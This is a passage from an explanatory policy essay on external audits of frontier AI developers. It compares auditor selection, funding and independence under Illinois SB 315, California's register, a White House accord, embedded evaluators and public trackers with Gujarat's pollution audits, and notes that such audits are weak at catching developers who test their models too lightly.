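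Deeper audits also carry more security risk, because auditors see training records, internal documents and eventually the model's weights. The paper suggests borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small separate team reads the confidential files and passes on only its conclusions. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

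Auditors can have conflicts of interest too, and the paper suggests several ways to limit them. Companies and auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. A separate body would audit the auditors. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work or influence if audits became routine. A developer could fairly raise this conflict of interest, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

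### Audit laws and pledges by December 2026

On 7 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From 2028, developers of the largest models will need an audit every year if they earned more than $500m in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a level 2 audit would cost $1m, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company just over that threshold.

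In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. It can't make payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has reason to be lenient. Gujarat's old system also had rules against bad audits, and they failed while factories could choose their auditors. Illinois has none of the reforms that Duflo and her colleagues tested in Gujarat.

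The audit is also a weak check on under-elicitation, because the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, not whether it tested hard enough. The Act requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer whose framework commits it to little elicitation can test weakly and pass. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The public and the state receive a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

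California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors but don't require an audit. A register of AI auditors, the approach California has taken up, can help a developer find a competent auditor, but it doesn't reduce the auditor's incentive to be lenient if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that appointed a lenient auditor would risk only its reputation.

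Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, could see much more. Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. METR's unpaid investigation of Anthropic that autumn gives some idea of what such access can reveal. But the company still decides whom to let in, and it can go back on its pledge.

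Public trackers don't need a developer's invitation. Stein-Perlman's reviews and the Future of Life Institute's index compare companies using what the companies publish, and the companies neither commission nor pay for the work. Trackers can shame a company into disclosing its token budgets, but they can't find a dangerous ability that the developer missed unless they also test the model. Trackers that run tests may need outside funding, which sometimes comes from a developer, as it did for Epoch AI's work on FrontierMath.

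| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main limit as a check on weak testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits since 2015 | Software, at random | The factory, at a fixed price | Depends on a standard way to measure |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Covers compliance, not the strength of tests |
| California's register | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Addresses competence, not leniency |
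| White House accord | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Has no legal force |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, by invitation | Varies; METR takes no payment | The developer can end the access |
| Public trackers | The tracker chooses its own subjects | The tracker or its donors | Mostly limited to published information |

Illinois could move closer to Gujarat's system without spending public money on the audits by assigning an auditor to each developer and fixing the fee. It would also have to extend the audit to the tests themselves and let the state see the full report. For now, the shortage of auditors may be the harder problem, since a state that drew them at random in 2028 might have very few to choose from. Latham & Watkins expects the Act's requirements to considerably reduce the number of eligible auditors, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety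 and many AI safety researchers lack audit experience or sufficient independence.
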